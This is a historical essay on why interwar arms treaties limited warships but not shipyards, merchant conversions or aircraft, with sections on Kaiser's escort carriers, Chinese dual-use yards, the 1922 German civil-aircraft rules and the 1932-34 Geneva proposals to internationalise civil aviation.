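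Kaiser built them at Vancouver, Washington, in a yard that had not existed before the war. The Maritime Commission had spent $26 million on it, according to Naval Marine Archive's *Kaiser Vancouver, Vancouver WA*. The yard laid the keel of its first ship, a standard wartime freighter called a Liberty ship, on 15 April 1942 and delivered the ship in 98 days. It then switched to tank landing ships. The first spent 95 days on the slipway, and most later ones about 35.

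Designers planned the new ships as carriers from the start, not as conversions, but used merchant standards and welded sections that workers could prefabricate. Admiral Emory Land, who headed the Maritime Commission, described them as merchant vessels. The first took eight months from keel laying to commissioning, and the last took 101 days. The yard delivered all 50 between July 1943 and July 1944, almost one a week.

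Each displaced 8,188 tons by the treaty measure, so the 50 totaled about 409,000 tons. A single yard thus delivered in one year three times the carrier tonnage that the Washington treaty had allowed the whole United States.

The same merchant programme produced other naval ships, but no battleships, cruisers or destroyers. In addition to the carriers, Naval Marine Archive's *S-Type Special-Purpose Ships* lists 75 tank landing ships, 96 corvettes (small escorts), 64 attack ships and 2 cable ships.

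A peacetime government could hardly have done the same without being noticed. Vancouver had about 18,000 people in 1941. HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington state history, reports that the yard employed 38,000 at its peak and that new housing projects in the area held 45,000.

### The time to a first flight deck

The table compares three American ships that entered service by different routes. Essex was the first ship in the navy's main wartime class of fleet carriers, the large, fast ships meant to fight other carriers.

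| | Converted cargo ship | Series building on merchant lines | Fleet carrier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First ship | Long Island | Casablanca | Essex |
| Work began | March 1941 | November 1942 | April 1941 |
| Commissioned | June 1941 | July 1943 | December 1942 |
| Time taken | 88 days | 8 months | 20 months |
| Speed (knots) | 16.5 | 19 | 33 |
| Aircraft | 21 | 27 | about 90 |

Suppose a government starts on all three routes on the same day and matches these times. After three months it has one slow carrier with 21 aircraft. After eight months it receives the first series-built ship. After 20 months the fleet carrier is ready, and by then a yard like Kaiser's has delivered all 50 of its ships, which together have room for 1,350 aircraft.

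That total exaggerates the advantage of merchant methods, because Kaiser's yard had 12 slipways and the fleet carrier occupied one. For each slipway, the yard produced room for

50 × 27 ÷ 12 ≈ 113 aircraft

which is only about a quarter more than one fleet carrier could hold. The comparison is rough, since a ship leaves its slipway at launch and workers finish it afloat. The real start also came earlier than the table suggests: the first Casablanca-class ship entered service 13 months after Roosevelt approved the programme.

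The small carriers did well at protecting convoys, supporting landings and carrying aircraft to distant bases. In August and October 1943, aircraft from Card, one of the converted C3 cargo ships, sank eight German submarines on the ship's first two patrols. But the carriers could not outrun a battle fleet. Off the Philippine island of Samar in October 1944, six of the Casablanca class met Japanese battleships and cruisers, whose gunfire sank Gambier Bay. The Americans drove the Japanese off with the help of a few small escorts and aircraft from other carriers.

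Breakout time therefore depends on which ships a rival fears. A government worried about fleet carriers has up to 20 months' warning at the American wartime pace, or about 38 at the pre-war average, while one worried about any ship able to launch aircraft might have three. Converting Long Island and building the last Casablanca-class carrier each took less time than the four months' notice that the 1936 London treaty required.

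### Why the treaties left merchant yards alone

The interwar treaties limited ships and left shipyards alone. Their texts do not explain why, but the rest of their terms suggest several reasons.

The powers needed their shipyards, partly because the Washington treaty scheduled replacement battleships from 1931 onwards and each navy had to keep the ability to build them. Admiral Beatty had feared that Britain would lose this ability. Merchant yards also built the ships on which trade depended. After 1918 the Allies faced a similar difficulty on land when Germany argued that it needed its factories to earn money for reparations.

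A limit on yards would also have added little protection against new battleships, since rivals could already watch the few yards able to build one. If the negotiators had wanted to restrict production, the works that made heavy guns and armour would have been better targets than slipways. Vaynman and Volpe similarly argue that governments can control nuclear weapons partly by controlling the specialised plants that produce the fissile material they need. Hughes's abandoned ban on making parts in advance was the nearest naval equivalent.

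Checking merchant yards would have required much more access than checking ships. The American Act of 1936, for example, required builders with subsidised contracts to open their records, premises and unfinished ships to the Maritime Commission's agents. A government could demand this of its own contractors, but foreign inspectors with the same rights would have seen any warships under construction in the next berth.

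A cap on existing yards would have missed Kaiser's Vancouver yard, which had not yet been built in 1936. The latent capacity behind it then consisted of steel mills, welding techniques and people who knew how to organise large projects.

### Shared docks in China

Commercial shipbuilding is now far more concentrated than it was between the wars. Funaiole (2026), a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Congress in July 2026 that China's share of world output had risen from less than 5 per cent in 2000 to more than 53 per cent in 2025. The American share had fallen from 0.11 per cent in 2024 to effectively nothing in 2025.

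Many of the Chinese yards build both merchant ships and warships, according to CSIS's *Ship Wars* (March 2025). Drawing on that research, Container News' *How global shipping Is financing China's navy without knowing it* estimates that 15 per cent of China's active yards produce 40 per cent of its commercial tonnage and nearly all its major surface warships. Merchant orders also keep the production lines busy when the navy needs fewer ships, as CSIS's *Murky Waters* explains.

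The clearest example is the shipyard on Changxing Island, near Shanghai, that built Fujian, China's third aircraft carrier. Before assembly could start, the yard had to move a large container ship built for a foreign customer out of the dry dock, according to CSIS's *The Threat of China's Shipbuilding Empire*. The halls that made sections of the carrier often make parts of merchant ships too.

These arrangements weaken one of Vaynman and Volpe's reasons for rating military and civilian ships as easy to distinguish, which is that naval and commercial yards build in different ways. The finished ships are still easy to tell apart, as with Fujian and the container ship that had occupied its dock. An outsider would have more trouble judging what a fabrication hall will make next year, just as it is hard to tell from outside a data centre what its chips are computing.

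China's commercial tonnage is also a poor measure of how many warships it could build, because a warship needs weapons, sensors and specialised workers that a bulk carrier does not. A sudden switch to warships would be hard to hide, because foreign companies would notice if their orders stopped. They buy 75 per cent of the ships built at China's dual-use yards, according to CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry*.

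### Missile launchers in shipping containers

Photographs that appeared in December 2025 showed a small Chinese container ship, Zhong Da 79, with missile launchers on its deck. TWZ's *Chinese Cargo Ship Packed Full of Modular Missile Launchers Emerges* counted 60 launch tubes in containers, two-thirds as many as on an early American Arleigh Burke-class destroyer. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* confirmed from satellite images that the ship was in Shanghai, but counted at least 48 tubes. The counts differ over whether each of the three rows was four or five containers wide.

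The ship also carried radars, decoy launchers and a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton noted in *Chinese Q Ship* that the tubes looked like those loaded into Chinese destroyers, which can fire at aircraft, ships and targets on land. No one can tell from photographs of closed tubes whether they held missiles or whether the ship could guide them.

Zhong Da 79 spent mid-April to mid-August in a small regional shipyard, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Has Turned a Small Container Feeder Into an Arsenal Ship*. If the yard was preparing it for weapons, the conversion took up to four months. The next change was much faster. By early January, a truck-mounted drone catapult had replaced most of the launchers, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters* (2026).

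The ship was easy to recognise as armed because its weapons were in view. Even the extra life rafts, probably for a larger crew, were a clue. An observer would have had more difficulty a week earlier, before the weapons were aboard. A liner of 1914 needed stronger decks before it could take guns, and Article XIV at least addressed that work. But a container ship's deck is already built to bear stacks of heavy containers and has fittings that lock them in place. A navy could keep the launchers ashore until a crisis, as Britain did with its 6-inch guns.

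Vaynman and Volpe scored pickup trucks as hard to distinguish. By the same reasoning, container ships would score as harder to distinguish than warships if navies widely adopted such weapons, but one photographed ship is not evidence of wide adoption. A treaty limiting armed container ships would probably have to count the launchers, which are far smaller than a hull and much easier to hide.

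## Why the treaties limited carriers but not aircraft

The treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the number of aircraft, whether based on carriers or ashore. Hughes's opening proposal had already left out naval aircraft. The Washington Conference still asked a committee of experts from the five powers whether governments could limit the "Numbers, Character and Use" of aircraft, a phrase from the title of the committee's report as printed in the American magazine Aviation (1922).

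According to a press cable of 29 December, Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921), the experts could not recommend limits on military aeroplanes because nobody could limit the peacetime aeroplanes that were easy to convert for war. Their full report also gave other reasons, some unrelated to dual use.

### The measures the experts rejected

*Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), a legal study of air warfare, sets out the committee's reasoning, which began with commercial aviation. The experts thought it inconceivable that governments would hold back a new means of transport by limiting airliners, unless they openly meant to reduce one another's air power. But airliners were a basis of air power. They needed speed to compete with other transport, range for future Atlantic routes and lift to carry passengers and goods, and they might one day need altitude to fly in thinner air. Military aircraft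 needed the same four qualities. Manufacturers could design a commercial aircraft to serve in war after large changes, small ones or "even with none at all".

The committee then asked whether it could limit military aircraft alone. The obvious measure was a number for each country, but the committee needed a basis for setting it. Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, explained in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922) that the battleship shares might have reflected each power's naval needs or wealth, but the negotiators used the approximate strength of the existing fleets. Doing the same for aircraft would have made permanent a French lead that Britain already found alarming. The experts also considered tying air forces to the size of armies and navies. They could not agree on that either, partly because some governments wanted aircraft to defend their coasts while others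 preferred older methods.

A limit on numbers alone would also have encouraged each country to build larger and more powerful aircraft. Preventing this would have required limits on the aircraft's characteristics too, which again raised the problem of airliners, which the committee had decided not to restrict.

The experts also considered several other measures: tonnage, horsepower, types of aircraft and engine, personnel, and military air budgets. Each had its own drawbacks, but they found "one insuperable objection" to them all. A government that reached its military limit could expand its civil aviation instead. A cap on horsepower or personnel would not have covered the engines in airliners or the pilots who flew them.

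A limit on military air budgets could have failed because it would not have covered civil subsidies. France's subsidies for civil aviation rose from 1.6 million francs in 1919 to 45.4 million in 1922, and they helped to build up a reserve of aircraft and pilots and to expand the aircraft industry.

Italy's delegates were less pessimistic and argued, in a note attached to the conference's resolution, that the powers could limit the number of pilots in their permanent military forces. This would have slowed the growth of regular air forces, but a government could still have trained reserve pilots through its airlines.

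The committee concluded that limits on military aeroplanes were not practicable "at the present time" for four reasons. It could find no fair basis for dividing aircraft among the powers, a problem that would have existed even without commercial aviation. It could also find no technical method of limiting aircraft and no means of enforcing one. Finally, air power was linked to a commercial industry that the committee did not think governments could limit.

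### Aeroplanes and airships

Aircraft were also harder to count than battleships. In March 1922 one British member of parliament put the French air force at 126 squadrons and another put it at 240. Even a government's figures for its own aircraft depended on what it counted. Britain's air minister reported 1,938 machines, of which 773 were in active use, and thought about 70 per cent of those were serviceable. Britain's total could therefore be given as 1,938, 773 or about 540 aircraft, whereas it had 22 battleships and battlecruisers by any method of counting.

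The experts made an exception for airships, which they thought governments could limit. Airships had civilian uses too, and German companies had carried paying passengers in them before the war. But a large airship was longer than most warships and needed an enormous shed, so a foreign government could count the airships, or at least the sheds. An airship's volume was also a rough measure of how much it could lift.

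Vaynman and Volpe note that civilian airships were slow to convert to military use, which is another reason to think airships were easier to control. Military airships needed new gondolas with bomb bays and gun positions, and Germany built special high-altitude types during the war because its commercial airships were unsuitable.

The powers did not limit airships either, although the experts thought a limit was practicable. That opinion gave no government a reason to want a limit, and few governments had enough large airships to worry their rivals.

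### Nine rules for a civil aircraft

In Germany, the Allies had to define what counted as a civil aeroplane. The Treaty of Versailles had banned German military and naval aviation, and for a time the Allies stopped Germany from building any aircraft. When they allowed civil production to resume in 1922, they needed a way to decide which new machines were really military. In April the Council of Ambassadors, which supervised the peace terms, issued nine rules. An aircraft that failed any of the tests below counted as military, whatever its owner used it for.

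| Feature | Limit for a civil aircraft |
|---|---|
| Speed, fully loaded, at 2,000 metres | 170 km/h |
| Ceiling, fully loaded | 4,000 metres |
| Useful load, including crew and instruments | 600 kg |
| Fuel and oil | 800 × 170 ÷ *V* grams per horsepower |
| Engine of a single-seater | 60 horsepower |
| Armour or fittings for weapons | None |
| Volume of a rigid airship | 30,000 cubic metres |

In the fuel rule, *V* is the aircraft's speed in kilometres per hour. A faster machine could carry less fuel for each horsepower, so the rule in effect limited range. An engine of the time burned roughly 250 grams per horsepower each hour. At full power, an aircraft with the maximum fuel could therefore fly for (800 × 170 ÷ *V*) ÷ 250 hours, and multiplying by *V* gives the distance:

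800 × 170 ÷ 250 = 544 km

The speed cancels out, so every aircraft had about the same maximum range, though cruising at lower power extended it somewhat. Other provisions required German manufacturers to report new construction, and limited engine stocks and the number of student pilots to what commercial aviation ordinarily needed.

The rule on single-seaters was a sensible way to identify fighters, since no airline needed a fast aircraft with room only for its pilot. Bombers were much harder to distinguish from civil aircraft. If the crew and instruments weighed 200 kg, a legal civil aircraft could still lift 400 kg, or about 880 pounds. The Gotha bombers that raided London in 1917 carried 850 pounds, according to Royse, and the lighter French bombers of 1922 about 700. The French bombers could fly much higher and further than the rules allowed a German airliner to go, but a legal airliner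 could carry as much. The Allies could hardly have set the load limit much lower without making air transport useless.

German firms got around the rules mainly by working abroad. Dornier built flying boats in Italy, Rohrbach built aircraft in Denmark, and Junkers had factories in Sweden and near Moscow. Junkers also fitted a three-engined airliner with weak engines to satisfy the inspectors, although the airframe could take stronger ones. Its Swedish subsidiary sold a bomber version to the Soviet Union. Inspectors could measure an aircraft's speed, but not how fast it would go with different engines. The speed limit on exempt naval auxiliaries had the same weakness.

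The rules also became inconvenient for the Allies. Under the peace treaty, their aircraft could fly over Germany freely only until 1 January 1923. After that, Germany refused entry to foreign aircraft that exceeded the limits imposed on German ones, and it seized some French airliners that landed there. France wanted to fly to Prague and Warsaw, and the direct routes crossed Germany. Ordinary airliners were also outgrowing the limits, which had been set in 1922. Under an agreement signed in Paris in May 1926, the Allies dropped the technical limits and Germany gained equal commercial rights. The ban on German military aircraft remained, but the Allies no longer had a numerical definition of a civil aircraft.

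France had never trusted that German airliners were purely commercial, and events in the next decade partly justified its suspicion. In the mid-1930s the new German air force used a militarised version of the Junkers Ju 52 airliner as one of its first standard bombers, and flew it in the Spanish Civil War. The aircraft was slow and poorly defended, and purpose-built bombers soon replaced it, but it was available immediately when Germany was rebuilding its air force.

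### What the naval treaties left uncounted

The carrier limit indirectly limited aircraft at sea, because most combat aircraft needed a flight deck to operate far from land. It did not cover seaplanes on battleships and cruisers, or any aircraft based ashore. A limit on "naval" aircraft would have been awkward to write, because in Britain the Royal Air Force, not the navy, controlled the fleet's aircraft for most of the interwar period. A ceiling on aircraft belonging to navies would have restricted the United States and Japan, whose navies had their own, far more than Britain.

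Navies expanded their aviation at very different rates. The figures below mix programmes with aircraft in service, so they are more useful for showing the scale of each navy's effort than for ranking the navies.

| Navy | Date | Aircraft | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Japan | About 1922 | 90 | Programme of 15 squadrons of six |
| United States | 1926 | 1,000 | Target set by Congress for 1931 |
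| Japan | 1937 | 827 | Planned additions to land-based groups |
| United States | 1938 | 3,000 | Minimum strength authorised by Congress |
| Britain | September 1939 | 232 | Front-line aircraft of the Fleet Air Arm |

No treaty made Congress choose 1,000 aircraft or stopped it from tripling the number twelve years later.

Japan was held to a lower ratio in ships, so it had the strongest reason to use the freedom to build aircraft. The government funded weapons that the 1930 treaty did not limit, which partly placated officers who resented the treaty. A building programme approved in 1931 included 14 new land-based air groups, and a second one in 1934 added eight more.

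Most navies used shore-based aircraft for patrols and coastal defence. Japanese planners wanted theirs to attack an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before it met Japan's smaller line of battleships. This required aircraft able to carry a torpedo far out to sea and return. Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who ran the technical side of naval aviation in the early 1930s, promoted the idea. The result was Mitsubishi's twin-engined G3M bomber, which first flew in 1935 and in later versions had a range of more than 4,000 km. An island airfield with such aircraft could do part of a carrier's work without counting against Japan's treaty tonnage.

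An airfield could not move with the fleet. Until the end of 1936, the 1922 treaty's freeze on Pacific bases also covered Formosa (now Taiwan) and other Japanese islands. In August 1937, Japanese G3M bombers flew from Formosa across the sea to attack targets in China.

Salmond had foreseen the danger to battleships in July 1922, when he criticised the treaty for restricting them while leaving their "most formidable enemy" free to grow. On 10 December 1941 Japanese naval bombers, which no naval treaty had ever limited, flew from airfields in Indochina and sank the battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya. Repulse was on the treaty's list of ships that Britain could keep.

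The G3M also shows that military aircraft could be converted to civilian use. Mitsubishi turned some of the bombers into transports, and in 1939 a Japanese newspaper sent one around the world, so foreign airports received a modified bomber with a civil registration.

### Too hard to tell apart, or too new to give up?

The committee blamed civil aviation for its failure to find a limit. A more cynical explanation is that governments did not want to restrict a weapon whose value they were only beginning to discover.

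The timing supports the cynics, because governments had some reason to think they were giving up an old weapon, the battleship, and keeping a new one, the aeroplane. In the summer of 1921, a few months before the conference, American airmen bombed captured German ships in tests, and the battleship Ostfriesland sank within 22 minutes of the first heavy bomb. Senator Borah, whose resolution had led to the conference, told the Senate that the battleship was "practically obsolete" while the aeroplane was just beginning.

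The British, French and Italian representatives at Washington were also unwilling to consider a draft code of rules for aircraft in war, though the American and Japanese representatives were ready to do so. Royse attributes the difference to geography, since the United States and Japan were beyond the reach of foreign bombers. Dual use cannot explain the refusal, because a rule against bombing towns would apply equally to a purpose-built bomber and a converted airliner, and nobody would need to tell them apart before a war. The powers instead referred the subject to a later commission of jurists, which produced a code in 1923, but by 1928 no government had formally approved it.

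However, delegates at Geneva were later willing to consider limits on aircraft even though the technology was new. Press' *Air Forces* (1927) reported that in April 1927 the commission preparing a general disarmament conference favoured a Swedish proposal to limit both the number of military aircraft and their total horsepower. Combining the limits answered one of the objections from 1921, because a country could not get around a limit on numbers by building giant bombers, or a limit on horsepower by building many small aircraft. Delegates thought that any agreement should last only five years because aviation was changing so quickly.

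In 1933 President Roosevelt regarded a ban on all use of aircraft in land and sea war as the ultimate goal, according to a telegram from Hull, *The Secretary of State to the American Delegate*. This was an aspiration and easy to express, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that no power wished to limit aircraft. By then the aeroplane was 30 years old and all the main air forces had experience of it. The Geneva conference still failed to agree on a limit, and governments feared converted airliners enough to debate placing airlines under international control.

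Neither explanation by itself accounts for why the treaties treated aircraft and battleships differently. Merchant ships were convertible too, yet the powers limited warships. An armed liner was a poor substitute for a cruiser and could not replace a battleship, whereas in 1922 a large transport aeroplane with bomb racks was a fairly good substitute for a bomber. Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy therefore argued in his introduction to Royse's book that if the powers abolished all their combat aircraft, the country with the largest commercial air fleet could take command of the air.

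The possibility of converting civil aircraft to military use therefore better explains why the experts could not design a satisfactory limit. Political reluctance helps to explain why their governments did not try an unsatisfactory one, such as Italy's proposed cap on pilots. Governments were reluctant more because of their relative strength in the air than because the aeroplane was new. Britain was so far behind France in 1922 that in 1923 it adopted a programme of 52 squadrons for home defence. France did not want to give up its lead, and Britain could not accept a treaty that preserved it. At sea, by contrast, the United States had won agreement by offering to scrap fifteen unfinished ships.

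### One score for more than a century

This history fits badly with Vaynman and Volpe's high distinguishability score for fixed-wing aircraft from 1903 to 2020. They write that military aircraft have always been distinct from civilian ones and have only become more so. Their entry discusses neither the Washington committee's report nor the nine rules for German aircraft, although both concern whether military and civilian aircraft can be told apart, which the score is meant to measure.

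Vaynman and Volpe's case is strongest for fighters. A fast single-seater with machine guns had no commercial use, and the Allies needed only one short rule to exclude it. Their case is weaker for bombers, the aircraft that most alarmed European governments. In the 1920s a bomber and a transport could have the same airframe and engines and similar performance. Vaynman and Volpe treat the overlap in transport as an exception, but in 1922 that exception included aircraft that could bomb the negotiators' capitals.

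The Washington experts were judging what aircraft might become as well as what existed, and some of the commercial aircraft they worried about were still hypothetical. The Ju 52's short career as a bomber suggests that airliners and bombers were becoming more different by the late 1930s, when speed and defensive guns mattered more. Compared with the best bombers of its day, an airliner converted in 1940 would have been much worse than one converted in 1922.

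A better coding would divide aircraft into at least two periods, as Vaynman and Volpe do for rockets, with the break in the later 1930s. Bombers would score low on distinguishability in the first period and high in the second. If integration was high throughout, early aircraft would move into the dead zone. The failures at Washington and Geneva, which count against the theory under the present coding, would then support it.

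The integration score is also open to question. Airlines in 1922 were few, small and dependent on subsidies, so civilian use was narrow by later standards. If integration was low, detection would instead have been the constraint, and intrusive inspection might have made an agreement possible. The Allies attempted such inspection in Germany, but only because they had won the war, and none of them offered to open its own aircraft factories on the same terms.

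## Proposals to place civil aviation under international control, 1932 to 1934

At the Washington Conference in 1922, experts declined to recommend limits on military aircraft, partly because a government could expand its airlines instead. France proposed taking airlines out of national control at the League of Nations' World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva on 2 February 1932. Under the idea, which supporters called the internationalisation of civil aviation, international bodies would own or control transport aircraft so that no government could turn them into bombers.

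### Why a ban on bombers led to the airlines

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Holman (2009) points out in *World police for world peace* that in the same speech Baldwin spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

Baldwin had good reason to mention the two measures together, because a ban on bombers required some control over airliners. Many people in Britain expected the next war to begin with an air attack on London that might force a surrender within weeks. The obvious remedy was for every country to scrap its bombers. But if airliners could carry bombs, the country with the most airliners would then be the strongest in the air, and its neighbours would refuse to scrap anything. The Washington experts had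 ruled out limits on airliners. France proposed, in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), that airlines could keep growing as long as no single government controlled them.

The more governments disarmed, the more airliners would matter militarily. In *Civil Aviation and Bombing*, an article in The Spectator, Squadron Leader Burchall (1935) guessed that Germany might have 300 modern airliners. That was a fifth of the 1,500 military aircraft that people then regarded as the standard for Britain, France and Germany, and three-fifths of the 500 that a British plan of 1933 would have allowed each of the largest air powers. If no country had any military aircraft, the 300 airliners would have had nothing to oppose them.

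### The French plans

André Tardieu, the French war minister, made his plan public before the conference's general debate began. The plan, set out in the League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932), would have required each government to forbid its citizens to build or use civil aircraft above a set empty weight. Only an international air transport service could operate heavier civil aircraft. The League could requisition these aircraft at any time, and governments would promise not to seize them.

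The plan also divided military aircraft by weight. Any state could keep the lightest, but it could keep heavier ones only if it agreed to lend them to the League against an aggressor and let the League inspect them. The heaviest would go to an international air force. France left all the weight limits blank for experts to fill in.

France wanted a similar bargain for battleships, under which only states that agreed to put their capital ships at the League's disposal could own any. This part of the plan had no clause on liners or merchant shipping, whereas France called the internationalisation of airlines a "necessary condition" of its limits on bombers.

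In April the French delegation explained that International Air Transport Unions would own the large aircraft, plan the routes and hire companies to fly them. All European countries would have to belong to the same union. Pilots and managers would come from the member states in agreed proportions, but airfields would remain national property and ground staff could be local. The unions would divide orders for new aircraft among the members' factories. France also argued that the scheme would save money, because governments were subsidising airlines that competed wastefully with one another.

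These arrangements had two weaknesses. First, international airliners would still have been parked overnight at national airfields, and a government prepared to bomb its neighbours would hardly have kept a promise not to seize them. Second, sharing out the orders would have kept factories in several countries practised at building large aircraft, so much of the latent capacity to build bombers would have stayed where it was.

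Some British supporters tried to deal with the danger of seizure. In 1934 the disarmament expert Philip Noel Baker proposed a League force of about 1,000 fighters, costing up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe spent on air forces. Detachments at airfields across Europe would watch for airliners being converted. The force's main bases would be in smaller countries such as Sweden, where no great power could easily take them over.

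A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin went further and proposed a corporation, World Airways, that would own the airfields as well as the aircraft and take no more than 10 per cent of its staff from any one country. The public could buy shares at post offices, and the company could not insure against war losses, so ordinary investors would lose money if war broke out.

### The resolution of July 1932

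On 23 July the conference adopted a resolution against all air attacks on civilians. It also agreed to abolish all bombing from the air, but only if governments settled how to enforce the ban. Governments would have to limit military aircraft, regulate civil ones and place the largest civil aircraft under an international regime.

By October the conference had made little progress on the hardest parts. De Madariaga (1932), in *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, noted that its technical bodies had not yet studied limits on numbers and had failed to agree on which aircraft were offensive weapons. A subcommittee had drafted rules on civil aircraft, crews, subsidies and publicity, but it had not yet dealt with supervision or the international regime, without which nobody could have enforced the rules.

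France narrowed its proposal in November. The League of Nations' *Memorandum by the French Delegation* (1932) suggested a European Air Transport Union to manage and supervise public air transport in Europe alone. The plan would still have required the League to have its own powerful air units, ready to act against any government that broke the rules.

### Britain's draft convention

Britain put forward a complete draft treaty on 16 March 1933. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) would have abolished bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". A permanent commission would then have looked for a way to abolish military aircraft entirely, which would have depended on effective supervision of civil aviation. If it found none, it would have worked out the minimum number of aircraft each country needed.

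In the meantime, each country would have to come down to a fixed number of military aeroplanes within five years:

| Country | Aeroplanes in service |
|---|---:|
| Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Soviet Union, United States | 500 each |
| Czechoslovakia, Poland, Spain, Yugoslavia | 200 each |
| Belgium, Netherlands, Portugal or other smaller powers | 150 or fewer |

Each power could hold another 25 per cent in immediate reserve. Britain proposed the same number of aircraft for the six largest powers, which avoided the argument over shares that had helped to defeat the experts in 1922. Japan would have been allowed as many aircraft as the other five, although it was held to a lower ratio at sea. British members of parliament objected. According to Hansard (1933), one asked why Japan should have as many aircraft as the British Empire, and another asked how Britain had decided that 500 would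 be enough for its police work abroad.

Germany was missing from the table. The draft held unlisted countries to their strength on 1 January 1933, which for Germany was officially zero.

The draft also limited military aeroplanes to an empty weight of 3 tons, which would have ruled out most heavy bombers, but it allowed exceptions for flying boats and troop-carriers. Troop-carriers were the military aircraft most like airliners, so if airliners could be turned into bombers, troop-carriers could be too.

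Under an annex on civil aviation, governments would ban civil aircraft built with war use in mind, along with any design features meant to make military fittings easier to install. They would not require airlines to employ people with special military training, and they would publish their subsidies. The League would receive details of each large aircraft's weight, purpose, usual route and home airfield. League inspectors could examine any civil aircraft at reasonable times, and a government would have to suspend the licence of any aircraft the inspectors believed broke the rules.

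The annex was much stronger than Article XIV, the Washington treaty's rule on merchant ships, because it provided for inspection. But it too depended on the designer's intention, and it concentrated on fittings, even though an airliner designed for passengers could carry bombs. An honest manufacturer could therefore have followed every rule in the annex and still produced an aircraft that neighbouring countries feared.

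### Ownership, supervision and design

The French and British texts contained three different ways of controlling civil aircraft.

| Method | Owner of large airliners | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership | An international body | No state has its own fleet to convert | Airfields and factories stay national |
| International supervision | Existing airlines | Registers, reports and inspections | Governments can expel inspectors and convert aircraft in a crisis |
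| Design rules | Existing airlines | No features meant for military use | An ordinary airliner can already carry bombs |

Governments would have given up much less under supervision than under international ownership. But an inspector who found no bomb racks on an airliner could confirm only that nobody had converted it yet. The amount of warning from inspections would depend on how long conversion took, and some people thought it would take only hours.

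### What the governments wanted

France wanted security against Germany before it reduced its own forces. Its plan would have put Germany's airlines under international control and given the League an air force to use against an aggressor. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites French archives to support a contemporary's claim that the plan's creators "did not mean to disarm at all". Their reasoning about airliners could still have been sound even if they were insincere, and British ministers who distrusted the plan accepted much of that reasoning.

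The German delegation called the plan "a beautiful fable lacking a moral", according to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*. Germany had no lawful air force and wanted other countries to disarm too, but its airlines dominated central European routes. International ownership would have taken away the main air strength Germany was allowed, while France could have kept its lighter military aircraft.

The Italians joked that Tardieu had looked at 57 armed states and proposed to create a 58th. The United States would not put its forces at the League's disposal. In February 1933 its delegate, Hugh Gibson, said that America's geographical position made the proposed control of civil aviation "neither feasible nor desirable" (*Regulation of Aviation*, Papers Past). No European airliner of the time could have bombed the United States and returned, so the controls would have restricted American airlines without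 making the country much safer.

Spain also submitted a plan, and its delegate, Salvador de Madariaga, wrote the October report on air forces. Smaller countries had less to lose from a common system because they had few aircraft to surrender and could not hope to match the great powers' air forces. They would also have received protection from the League.

Britain was divided over international control of civil aviation. At Geneva, Anthony Eden argued that aviation would bring "stark tragedy" unless governments regulated it. But Scovill, in *The Royal Air Force, the Middle East, and Disarmament, 1919-1934*, found that Air Ministry leaders feared a ban on military aircraft would help countries with larger airlines than Britain's. They also disliked the proposed remedy, an international airline system, because they expected France to have too much influence over it. In November 1932, Prime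 Minister Ramsay MacDonald faced a demand in parliament to reject any control that might impede civil aviation, according to Papers Past's *Britain's Scheme*.

Britain used aircraft to control parts of Iraq and the frontiers of India because they were cheaper than troops. The exception for police bombing concerned this practice and had little to do with airliners. It "produced a storm" when the conference discussed it in May 1933, according to Papers Past's *War from Air*. One sarcastic objection was that remote regions would enjoy a benefit of civilisation, being bombed, that people nearer the capital would not. The exception also had a practical flaw, because any bomber Britain kept for Iraq could have been used elsewhere.

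Critics later blamed Lord Londonderry, the air minister, for defeating the ban on bombing by defending this exception. Scovill concludes that Londonderry expressed views widely held in the government. Several ministers, the Government of India and most of the Empire's self-governing Dominions supported the Air Ministry's efforts to avoid early cuts.

### How good a bomber was an airliner?

In 1922, P. R. C. Groves, a retired British officer who had helped to monitor German disarmament, made the best-known case for convertibility. He argued that an aircraft able to carry passengers a certain distance at a certain speed could carry the same weight of bombs just as far and as fast. The comparison was reasonable at the time. Airminded (2006), a history blog, notes that many early airliners were surplus wartime bombers and that Handley Page developed its Hyderabad bomber from an airliner.

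Burchall was more cautious in 1935. Like the Washington experts, he thought a good bomber and a good airliner needed the same qualities. Airline pilots were also used to finding their way in bad weather. But they would need training to fly straight and level enough to aim bombs accurately, and using a converted airliner to fight off enemy fighters would be "suicidal". He thought an escort could defend the bombers, though the attacker would then need real fighters as well as airliners.

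This raised the possibility of banning bombers but keeping many short-range fighters, which could shoot down converted airliners but not attack distant cities. Burchall objected that raiders could choose cloudy weather. Noel Baker thought that fighters could not stop purpose-built bombers, but that a League force could defeat slower, converted airliners. If he was right, governments could have banned bombers without owning every airline, provided that a force they trusted kept enough fighters.

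The Junkers Ju 52, a German airliner that became a bomber, is the best available test of these arguments. According to All-Aero's *Junkers Ju.52/3m* (2025), the German air force adopted it as an auxiliary bomber in October 1933, the month Germany left the Disarmament Conference. It then equipped many bomber units because the planned Dornier Do 11 had problems. Soon after the Spanish Civil War began in 1936, Germany provided the Nationalists with 20 Ju 52s. These first carried troops from Morocco, and nine later formed a bomber unit.

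Warbirds Resource Group's *Junkers Ju 52* says the aircraft flew 5,400 offensive missions in Spain, including some against Guernica, but was considered obsolete as a bomber by late 1937. Germany used it to bomb Warsaw in 1939, after most German bomber units had better aircraft. An airliner design therefore gave Germany a useful bomber for about four years, mainly while it had few alternatives.

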